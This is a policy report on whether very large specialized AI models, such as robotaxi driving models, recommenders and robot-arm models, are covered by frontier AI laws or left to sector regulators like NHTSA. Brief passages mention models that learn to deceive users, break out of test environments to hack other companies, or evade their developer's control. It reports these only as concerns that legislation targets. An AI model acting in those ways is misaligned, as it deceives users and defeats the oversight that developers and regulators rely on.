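# Sector regulators or frontier AI law: who should govern large specialized AI models

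## Large specialized models and the two ways of regulating them

Some AI models do only one kind of work, such as steering a car, choosing the next video to show or moving a robot's arm. These specialized models differ from general-purpose models, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, which can competently write, translate, program and do many other tasks. Most rich countries have agencies that regulate road vehicles and consumer goods, and some now have them for online platforms too. These agencies encounter specialized models as parts of the cars, goods and platforms they already oversee. Since 2023, governments have also begun to write rules for the most powerful AI models themselves, which they usually identify by the amount of computation used to train them.

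A specialized AI model can also be very large. Suppose a company trains a driving model with as much computation as a leading chatbot took. The model only takes in a view of the road and outputs steering and braking. Someone has to decide whether the road-safety agency or the body that supervises the most powerful AI models should check it, or whether the two should divide the work.

### Counting the computation

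A developer trains a model by running it on a large amount of data and gradually adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with a computer's speed, which engineers give in FLOP per second.

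The simplest way to get the total is from the hardware. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models, gives this formula:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the time they run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip, and U is the share of that peak the chips reach in practice.

Take a hypothetical company that runs 100,000 chips for 60 days on its driving model. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second at best and manages 40% of that. Sixty days is 5,184,000 seconds, so the training compute is

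100,000 × 5,184,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

These inputs are all plausible. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip close to 10^15 operations a second and the usual length of a state-of-the-art training run at two to four months. Elon Musk's company xAI had a cluster of 100,000 such chips in July 2024. The 40% is the least certain input, since language-model training typically reaches 20% to 60% of peak speed. At 20% the total would be about 1 × 10^26 FLOP, and at 60% about 3 × 10^26. The run uses 144 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $260 million, excluding salaries, at $1.80 an hour, a rental price that Heim and Koessler themselves considered rather optimistic.

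This hypothetical driving model, called the example model from here on, would use an amount of training compute similar to that of well-known chatbots. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, though it marks the figure as speculative. The largest training run it knew of in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

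A developer can also estimate training compute from the model's design. For language models, the rule of thumb is C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the number of operations (FLOP), P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (small pieces of text) in the training run. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and the backward pass, which works out the corrections, takes about four, making six in total. Erben and colleagues used this formula to estimate 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, against 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. The formula suits driving models less well because many vision models apply the same parameters repeatedly across an image, so the amount of computation also depends on the image's size. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulators anyway, partly because a company can use it without revealing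 its architecture.

People still disagree about what counts toward a model's training compute. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. For the largest general-purpose models, the European Commission also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. It excludes failed experiments and safety testing, and it accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. The example model would still be above 10^26 FLOP if its developer had overestimated by 30%.

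### What specialized models do and how they fail

*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes the driving model built by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The model has a fast part and a slow part, a design that Waymo (2026) still described in August 2026. The fast part combines camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar signals for quick reactions. The slow part is a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, and it handles rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead when the lane itself is clear. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models, and fine-tuned it on driving data. Another component uses the output of both parts to predict what other road users will do and produce a trajectory for the car. Separate onboard software then checks that trajectory.

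The large versions of this model are too big to run in a car, so Waymo uses them as "teachers" and trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what they do, a process called distillation. Under the European Commission's counting rules for general-purpose models, a developer need not include the teacher's compute in the student's total. The model in the data centre might therefore exceed a limit that the model on the road stays well below, and anyone who wants to attach duties to "the model" has to specify which one. Waymo published no compute figure for either.

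A driving model's failures are physical and fairly easy to see. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

YouTube's recommender takes in what a viewer has watched and searched for and produces a ranked list of videos. Any harm comes from the pattern across many viewings and many viewers, and no single video need be dangerous. For example, a feed can keep steering a teenager toward videos about self-harm, or spread a rumour faster than its correction. Such patterns are much harder to identify than a car in a closed lane.

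Robot models can cause immediate physical harm. Google DeepMind's RT-2, a research model from 2023, takes in a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. Such a model can make the arm grip too hard, swing into a bystander, or carry out the right instruction on the wrong object. RT-2's developers made it by training a general-purpose model of images and text further on robot data. A trained model that developers turn into a specialized one is called a base model. Because both RT-2 and part of Waymo's system are built on general-purpose models, the line between specialized and general-purpose models is not a clean one.

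### Sector regulators and frontier AI laws

A sector regulator is a public body responsible for one industry or kind of product. It can use standards, approvals, investigations, recalls and fines, though few regulators have all of these powers. Some standards are a single number, such as the US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in the accessible parts of children's products (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). A regulator gives approval before a product or service reaches the public, and can narrow it later. California, which requires permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's cars from its freeways days before the November recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

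The cycle of investigation and recall can repeat. In June 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Five months later, another recall concerned closed freeway lanes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency for vehicle safety, also checks whether a remedy worked. On 6 November 2026 it opened a query into Waymo's software fix for cars that passed stopped school buses. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents came after the date Waymo gave for the fix being fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its…*.

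The European Union takes a different approach to online platforms. Its Digital Services Act requires those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services, regardless of the size of their recommenders. Similarly, a robotaxi that enters a closed lane is defective whether its model took 10^22 or 10^26 FLOP to train.

A frontier AI law puts duties on the developers of the most capable models, whatever the models are later used for. Typically the developer must test the model, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft, and write a risk framework that states which severe harms it looks for and what it will do if it finds signs of them. The EU's AI Act requires most of this for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a status it presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE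 Act set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and require incident reports, whistleblower protection and published risk assessments, according to *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026). Some of these laws also have wording about generality that may exclude a driving model, however large it is.

Frontier laws can also carry strong powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, order a model off the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Either system can therefore lead to a recall, but a sector regulator acts on a product such as a car, a toy or a feed, while a frontier regulator acts on the underlying model, possibly before any product exists.

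Lawyers call a rule "horizontal" if it applies across all industries and "sectoral" if it applies to only one. Frontier AI law is horizontal, but it covers very few models. Epoch AI projected that around 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. The first was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025.

### Regulating a use, a model or a developer

Horizontal regulation, which applies across the whole economy, can target uses of AI as well as models. In 2025 Texas considered a bill, HB 1709, that would have regulated uses in this way. Businesses would have had to write impact assessments for AI systems that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans, insurance, transport and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, use the bill as their example of use-based regulation and find it very burdensome. On their reading,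 an employer who posts a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the post.

Their more fundamental objection is that some dangers arise during training, and rules about use cannot address them. If a model has learned to deceive people, its users would have trouble detecting it. This argument is stronger for chatbots than for cars, because a road-safety agency can at least observe whether a car stops for a school bus, although it may struggle to find out why a car failed to stop.

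Rules for models place the burden on the developer and leave users freer. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required safety plans for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The weakness of such a threshold is that a model below it can still be very capable. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it almost certainly fell outside the bill.

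Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating developers. A law would apply to any company that spends, for example, more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research, and would cover how the company vets its staff and guards its secrets as well as its models. Insurance and banking law often works like this. Bommasani and colleagues are wary of customary company-level measures such as headcount, because these can miss small but influential developers and include big firms from other industries that are only trying out AI. A carmaker could easily be included this way. The $1 billion test would avoid that, because it counts only spending on models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks. For the same reason, it would miss the developer of the example model, even if that company spent several billion dollars a year on driving alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that they do not consider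 how to regulate narrow systems.

### Why legislators chose compute

Legislators have mostly chosen to regulate models, using a compute threshold, which is an amount of training compute above which a law's duties apply or are presumed to apply. Compute matters because general-purpose models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. Its appeal as a threshold is largely practical. It is a single number that developers can easily calculate from records they already keep, and cloud companies can check how much a customer used without seeing the customer's model or data. Compute also rises with spending, so a high threshold spares small firms and university laboratories.

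Timing may matter most. Bommasani and colleagues point out that developers can test a model only once they have finished it, and can measure its effect on the public only after release. They can estimate its training compute earlier. Months before the first test drive, when nobody could say how often the car would crash, the maker of the example model would know from its chip order and schedule that it would pass 10^26 FLOP. A law meant to ensure good security around a model during training needs a trigger that can be known before the model is finished.

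Even defenders of compute thresholds, such as Heim and Koessler, want them used only as an initial filter. They call compute a very crude proxy for risk and would use it to identify general-purpose models for closer examination, basing most decisions about safeguards on later tests. They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then studies the site in detail.

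There are three main positions on how far that reasoning applies to a model that only drives. The first would leave specialized models of any size to sector regulators. The second would bring the largest of them under frontier AI law. The third is a compromise in which sector regulators keep responsibility for the product and a central body handles questions about the model that those regulators cannot easily answer. The disagreement is over whether compute is a fair trigger for applying frontier AI law to specialized models, whether such models have cross-domain capabilities (abilities outside the field their makers had in mind), whether US agencies have the powers and skills for the job, and what lessons to draw from Britain, which has relied on its existing regulators.

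## Which large models frontier AI laws cover

The example model's training compute of 2 × 10^26 FLOP exceeds the threshold in every American and European frontier AI law. Current laws still do not cover it, because their definitions also include a generality test, which limits a law to models able to do many kinds of task. Several earlier American measures would have covered it because they applied to any model above a certain amount of compute.

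### Measures without a generality test

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to report to the federal government on "dual-use foundation models". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, sets out the order's two definitions of that term. The main one described a model trained on broad data, with tens of billions of parameters or more, that worked in a wide range of contexts and was very good at tasks that threaten security, such as helping amateurs to make biological weapons. The example model does not fit this description, because it works in one context and nothing it does would help anyone to build a weapon.

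The order also told the Department of Commerce to write precise technical conditions for reporting. Until it did, an interim rule applied to "any model that was trained using" more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That wording covers even a model that can only drive a vehicle. *Legal Considerations* treats the interim threshold as both necessary and sufficient, which is the more natural reading. The developer's lawyers could have argued instead that the interim rule only filled in a detail of the main definition, so that a model had to meet both. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the courts are unlikely to settle the point.

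California's SB 1047 took a similar approach, and its drafts show that legislators considered general ability but did not require it. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if it had taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train, or if its developer could reasonably expect it to match a 2024 model trained with that much compute on the benchmarks commonly used for foundation models. A driving model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have scored very poorly on those benchmarks and stayed outside the bill. The example model, with four times the compute, would have been covered regardless of its benchmark scores.

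The final version dropped the benchmark route and added a minimum training cost. It covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million, at the average market price of cloud computing when training began. The example model's training run costs about $260 million, well above the minimum. Its cost would fall below $100 million only if the rental price of a chip dropped from $1.80 to about 70 cents an hour.

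*Legal Considerations* explains the floor as a guard against over-inclusion, which means covering models that do not pose the risk a rule was written for. At 2024 prices the floor had no effect, because any training run above 10^26 FLOP cost more than $100 million. If computing had become much cheaper, the floor would have exempted models that cost less than that, but specialized models that cost more would still have been covered. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but it could not have added a generality test, so it could have exempted the example model only by raising the threshold for every model. The governor vetoed the bill, so these provisions never took effect.

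According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, New York's RAISE Act originally combined a similar compute threshold with a $100 million cost floor. The example model meets both conditions. The original Act also covered distilled models, such as the smaller ones that Waymo trains for its cars. A driving company might therefore have had duties for the model in its cars as well as the much larger one in its data centre.

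In March 2026 New York removed the cost floor and the distillation clause and adopted California's newer wording, so the Act no longer covers the example model.

### The three conditions in California, New York and Illinois

The newer wording comes from SB 53, which California passed a year after the veto of SB 1047. The law regulates developers of "frontier models", and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that these are a subset of foundation models. So a model of any size is outside the law if it is not a foundation model.

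Illinois adopted the same approach in SB 315, which, like New York's amended Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, a foundation model must be "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". California uses the same three conditions.

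The breadth of the example model's training data is debatable. Its developer might have used millions of hours of video from dozens of cities, showing all kinds of vehicles and pedestrians in rain, snow and darkness. That data covers a wide range of road conditions, but a much narrower range of human activity than the text and images used to train a chatbot. A court would probably consider it narrow for that reason, though the definition offers little guidance.

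The example model's adaptability is also debatable. An engineer could probably retrain it to drive a truck or a delivery robot, and perhaps to fly a drone. These could be considered distinctive tasks or a single task, moving a machine safely through space, performed with different machines.

The example model is not covered because it was not "designed for generality of output." It outputs only steering and braking, and its developer never meant it to output anything else. A model must meet all three conditions, so the arguments about the other two don't need to be settled. A video recommender of the same size fails the same condition because it produces only a ranked list, even though its data might cover nearly everything people watch.

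The three conditions suit a driving model much better than a robot model that follows arbitrary instructions. Google DeepMind's RT-2 produces only movements of a robot arm, which looks as narrow as steering, but a person can ask it in ordinary language to do many different things. A much larger successor might cook, sort parts and fold clothes. Such a model is narrow if "output" means the type of signal that leaves the model, but quite general if it means the useful work that results.

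The design condition has the practical advantage that a developer can apply it before training a model. Developers need to know that early whether they are covered, because these laws apply to anyone who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one. At that stage, a developer can estimate the compute and knows what it is designing, but it cannot know everything the finished model will be able to do. The disadvantage is that a model designed only for driving stays outside the law even if it later turns out to have abilities that its makers never intended.

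Omitting the word "foundation" from SB 53's definition of a frontier model can make the law appear to cover a specialized model that it doesn't. The bill-summary site PolicyRisk describes a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning. A driving company whose model exceeded that threshold would conclude from this description that the law covered the model.

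If the example model did count as a frontier model, its developer's obligations would depend on the company's revenue. Most of SB 53's obligations fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Illinois uses the same figure for its heightened duties. A robotaxi start-up with little revenue of its own might still exceed the threshold because of its parent company's revenue. But the threshold matters only for developers that the law already covers, so a large carmaker that trains only driving models would stay outside the law whatever its revenue.

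The risks these laws target also suggest that their drafters weren't thinking about traffic accidents. Davis Wright Tremaine finds Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk virtually identical to California's and New York's. Maldonado describes the harms as mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. A fault in thousands of cars at once could conceivably reach that scale, but an ordinary robotaxi crash would not.

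### The European Union and South Korea

The EU's AI Act uses a lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, which the example model exceeds twentyfold, but the threshold applies only to general-purpose models. Article 3(63) defines these as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as carrying systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP, or if the European Commission designates it as equivalent.

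The example model does one task, so it isn't a general-purpose model and Article 51 doesn't apply to it. The Commission can designate models under Article 51 based on their parameters, data, benchmark scores and number of users, among other things, but only if they are general-purpose. It couldn't designate a video recommender, even one with hundreds of millions of viewers.

As a rough rule, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The example model took about 2,000 times that much compute but cannot generate any of these. The rule is only an indication, and the Commission gives examples of models that fall outside the category despite their size because they do too few things, such as those built to transcribe speech, play games or model the weather. The speech transcriber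 is too narrow even though it generates text, so a model that only steers and brakes must be too narrow as well.

*Legal Considerations* calls the European definition much broader than either definition in Executive Order 14110. That is true for language models, because the European threshold is lower, but not for the example model, which the American interim rule covered and the AI Act does not.

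The European test also differs from the California, New York and Illinois laws because it is based on what a model can competently do rather than what its developer designed it for. Suppose the developer of the example model discovered after training that it could also control factory robots, plan warehouse layouts and pilot aircraft. The model would still fail the American design condition because its designers had intended none of this, but the European Commission would have a reasonable case for calling it general-purpose.

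In Europe, a developer that fails to show that its model isn't general-purpose can still contest whether it carries systemic risk. The 10^25 presumption is rebuttable, and Maldonado notes that a developer can try to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The developer of a driving model with a few unexpected skills would have a fair chance of succeeding. Under the American state laws, a developer can contest only whether its model meets the definition of a foundation model, because any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model, however poorly it performs.

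South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the older American measures. Its safety duties apply to AI systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative compute, a threshold set by decree. The Act doesn't require those systems to be general, but the decree adds conditions about how advanced the technology is and how widely and seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights. A robotaxi model of this size could plausibly meet those conditions, but the ministry in charge would decide whether it does. The Act also has a separate category of "high-impact" AI, which is defined by use rather than compute and includes important uses in transport.

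### Bills before Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the United States a federal definition. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The July text repeats the three conditions for a foundation model and the threshold of 10^26 operations. The example model falls outside this definition for the same reason that it falls outside SB 53's.

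The bill contains no explicit exemption for specialized models. They fall outside it only because of how it defines a foundation model, and an official in the Commerce Department could not change that definition. The official would have to review the compute threshold at least every two years and could raise it by regulation, after considering improvements in algorithms and hardware, but could not lower it. The bill requires thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. If a large driving model were to prove catastrophically dangerous, covering it would therefore fit the bill's stated purpose, but the official would have no power to do so.

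The July bill defines the dangers it covers more specifically than the state laws do. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping someone to develop a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A driving model acts with very little human oversight, but a person who causes a crash through a misjudgement has not normally committed murder or assault, so even a terrible motorway pile-up might fall outside the definition.

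The bill would place developers in tiers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) sets the "large" tier at revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, and the "very large" tier at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The bill counts three years of spending on AI of any kind, including fine-tuning, security and evaluation, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion test would leave out spending on driving models. Under the bill, a company that trains one frontier language model and also spends heavily on driving models could move into a higher tier, with more duties, because of its driving budget, even though the bill would not cover the driving models.

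Trahan has since revised the bill, so the July definition may change. In her 19 November announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, she summarized the new version and promised the full text later. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revision.

Two rival proposals appeared soon afterward. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would have government evaluators test frontier models inside the companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), uses the terms "frontier models" and "frontier labs" without defining them. It mentions models that break out of test environments and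 hack other companies, so large language models are the obvious target. But the bill's wording could still cover other kinds of models. Executive Order 14110 showed that a rule written with language models in mind can cover a driving model by using the words "any model".

Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. So even if Congress passed one of the bills, a driving company would still have to check the definitions in California, New York and Illinois.

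It may also have to deal with a federal review system that already operates. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI…* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's arrangement as licensing in practice. As of mid-October, the government had not published the framework, and Conner lists which models it covers among the open questions. Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as a way to write the same approach into law. Until the framework is public, the maker of the example model can't check its model against the definition, as it can with a statute.

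### A driving model made from a language model

Now suppose the company instead starts with a large language model that took 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to train, then trains it further on driving data with another 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The total is again 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the finished model still only steers and brakes. RT-2's developers used this approach, which affects several of the answers.

| Measure | Trained only on driving | Words that decide | Made from a language model |
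|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, interim rule (revoked) | Covered | "any model" | Covered if the base model's compute counts |
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Covered | More than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Covered by the fine-tuning clause |
| RAISE Act before March 2026 | Covered | Compute threshold and $100 million | Covered if the base model's compute counts |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | Not covered | "designed for generality of output" | Probably not, but the base model is |
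| EU AI Act | Not covered | "significant generality" | Depends on who trained the base model and what the new one can still do |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Possibly | No generality test, but extra conditions in the decree | Possibly, since compute is cumulative |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Not covered | "designed for generality of output" | Probably not, but the base model is |

Under the measures without a generality test, starting from a language model could have made coverage less certain. The driving stage alone uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the 10^26 limit. At $1.80 per chip-hour it costs less than $80 million, which is also below a $100 million floor. Coverage therefore depends on whether the base model's training counts. If one company did both stages, ignoring the first would be odd. If the driving company took a finished model from another company, it could argue that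 its own training run was below the limit. The interim rule in Executive Order 14110 did not address this.

SB 1047 addressed this problem directly. It covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the developer used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP for the fine-tuning and spent more than $10 million on it. In the example, the base model is covered and the driving stage used twice the required compute, so the new model is covered too. The clause would not have applied if the company had used only 2 × 10^25 FLOP on driving, at a cost of about $25 million, or if the base model had been too small to be covered, say 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

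The newer American definitions count the base model's training compute toward the threshold. The FRONTIER Act includes the original training run along with any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". SB 53 has a similar rule. A developer therefore cannot stay below the threshold by splitting one large run into a base stage and a fine-tuning stage. For example, a language model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP becomes a frontier model if its developer improves it with another 3 × 10^25, because the total exceeds the threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

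For the driving model, however, the compute total matters only if the finished product is a foundation model. The model now easily meets two of the three conditions, because its training data include a large part of the internet as well as road footage, and an engineer could probably turn it back toward language with modest effort. The obstacle is again the design condition, since the company that added the driving stage designed its product to drive. On that view, the law does not cover the model. A regulator could answer that the product is a modified version of a model designed for generality, and that the rule on fine-tuning rests on the assumption that a modified foundation model can remain one.

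The first reading seems better when the model can no longer do anything except drive. It is weaker if the company keeps some of the language ability, perhaps so that the car can explain its decisions or chat with passengers. A system that can still write an essay looks a lot like a language model that has learned to drive.

The wording can be read either way on whether a company that adapts another developer's model must count the original training run. Suppose a carmaker takes the 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP language model and adds 10^23 FLOP of training for an in-car assistant that remains good at many tasks. On a literal reading, the total includes the original run, so the carmaker has a model above the threshold after doing less than a thousandth of the training. The carmaker could reply that it had not "trained" a frontier model in any ordinary sense, and that the original run counts only for the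 developer that carried it out.

Whether or not the driving model is covered, the base model is a foundation model above 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 already covers its developer, and the New York and Illinois laws will from January. If the driving company trained the base model, it becomes a frontier developer even if it never sells that language model. The July FRONTIER Act makes this explicit by defining covered models to include those "made available or used" in commerce.

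Under EU law, the answer depends on who trained the model. If one company does both stages of training, the Commission's guidelines treat the later development as part of the same model's life, and the Act counts pre-training and fine-tuning together. The company would have the duties of a systemic-risk model's developer from the base stage onward, and using the model in a car would not be enough to end them. The company might still argue that the version in the car had become too narrow for the Act to cover.

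If the driving company adapts another company's model, the Commission treats it as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A third of 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP is about 4.7 × 10^25, so the driving stage, at 6 × 10^25, is large enough. The resulting model must also be general-purpose, so the driving company takes on the provider's duties if the model keeps the language model's other abilities, but not if it can only drive. If the driving stage used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the company would not take on those duties in either case, and the duties for the base model would stay with the company that trained it.

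## The case for leaving specialized models to sector regulators

Current American and European frontier AI laws mostly leave a model trained only on driving to the agencies that regulate road vehicles. Some people think it should stay that way however large such models become. They have several reasons, most of which don't depend on the others.

### The White House and other supporters

The US administration is the most powerful supporter of leaving specialized models to sector regulators. The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026), published in March, says that "Congress should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It recommends that Congress rely instead on "existing regulatory bodies with subject matter expertise" and on industry-led standards. At a House hearing in January, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said he wanted the Food and Drug Administration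 (FDA) to keep regulating AI-powered medical diagnostics (IAPP, 2026). He added, "Anyone who's developing a drone should continue to be regulated by the FAA", the aviation agency.

By the same logic, the road-safety agency NHTSA would keep authority over cars that use the example model, but nobody would have clear responsibility for the model's training. The framework would stop states from regulating AI development, on the ground that it is inherently interstate, but would not create a federal rulemaker. It does ask Congress to ensure that national-security agencies can understand frontier models' capabilities. So even the White House accepts that the road, drug and aviation agencies can't answer every question about the most powerful models.

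These are only recommendations, and the politics have changed since. In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed a framework that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In September, the administration announced an executive order and an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised working with those companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Democrats take the majority in January (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Members of the new Congress want heavier regulation, but a bill would have to survive a presidential veto (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*).

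Londoño writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally favours light regulation. In June the Cato Institute (2026) recommended first checking whether existing rules cover a concern, then responding narrowly to problems with specific applications. In its response to the White House framework, the institute divided AI into five layers (energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications) and argued that each may need a different mix of federal and state regulation.

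The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has a more direct interest, because it invests in AI start-ups. Two of its staff, Appenzeller and Perault (2025), object in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that compute and cost thresholds regulate the development of AI instead of its use. A start-up could raise $260 million to train the example model before it had earned anything, and a compute threshold would subject it to the same rules as a large company. Appenzeller and Perault would regulate applications instead, and exempt companies with low revenue. The exemption makes less sense for road safety, since a small company's robotaxi can do as much damage as a large company's.

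### Harm depends on the setting

If a model's danger depends mainly on the setting where people use it, and the sector regulator already knows how to measure what goes wrong there, that regulator is the best judge of whether the model is safe enough.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) illustrates the first premise with a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so it needs a limit on how hard it can push. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach. The model could be identical in both places, so a body that examined only the model wouldn't know which safeguard to ask for.

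Safety engineers have tried to assess components without knowing how they will be used, and McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric motor. A carmaker might fit one motor to each wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels. Analysing every possible arrangement was more complex than analysing the one used in an actual car.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that specialized models are also easier to test than general-purpose ones. The developer trained the model to do one thing, so testers know what to measure. They can limit the test to situations the model will encounter, and another team can repeat it. However, Wang and colleagues mostly have in mind systems for decisions such as hiring and lending, and driving models are harder to test. A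 lender can compare a credit model's predictions with what happened to past borrowers. A recorded drive is less useful because, if the model brakes earlier than the human driver did, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next.

Carmakers naturally like this argument. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, their US trade group, says in *Artificial Intelligence and the Auto Industry* that risk "depends on the specific context in which the technology is used". That is right about cars, but the argument's premise about measurement is much weaker for recommender systems. A road agency can count crashes per million miles, while there is no equally accepted measure of how much a feed harms teenagers.

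The argument is also weaker when a developer builds the driving model from a language model. Wang and colleagues still treat such a model as general-purpose after fine-tuning. McDermid and colleagues think the safety analysis of the base model then matters to the final product, but they concede that maritime agencies, for example, have neither the legal powers nor the capacity to assess general-purpose models themselves.

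### Powers that already exist

Product law usually applies whether or not a product contains AI. The FDA's approval process covers every medical device, and by autumn 2024 the agency had approved more than 900 that use AI, according to the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that agencies can start immediately under existing law, without waiting for a divided Congress to pass a new one or set up a new regulator.

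*Enabling American Innovation Through a National Safety Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Owens, 2025) makes this case for cars, arguing that federal regulators should use their existing authority to bring driverless vehicles fully into the national fleet. Owens, a former acting administrator of NHTSA, is now chief legal and policy officer of Nuro, a self-driving company, but wrote in a personal capacity. In 2025 the main industry groups for carmakers and technology companies asked the transport secretary to treat NHTSA as the sole regulator of self-driving hardware, software and operation (Insurance Journal, 2025).

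This argument works only if regulators' existing powers are strong enough. *Advocates Urges You to Oppose the AI Moratorium Language* points out that no minimum federal safety standards cover the performance of autonomous vehicles. NHTSA can still pursue a recall for a defect, but it has no minimum level of driving skill to enforce. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, the group that published the paper, therefore wants states to keep their own protections. Making NHTSA the sole regulator of "operation" would presumably leave less room for permits like California's, so this version of the sector approach could mean less regulation than drivers have now.

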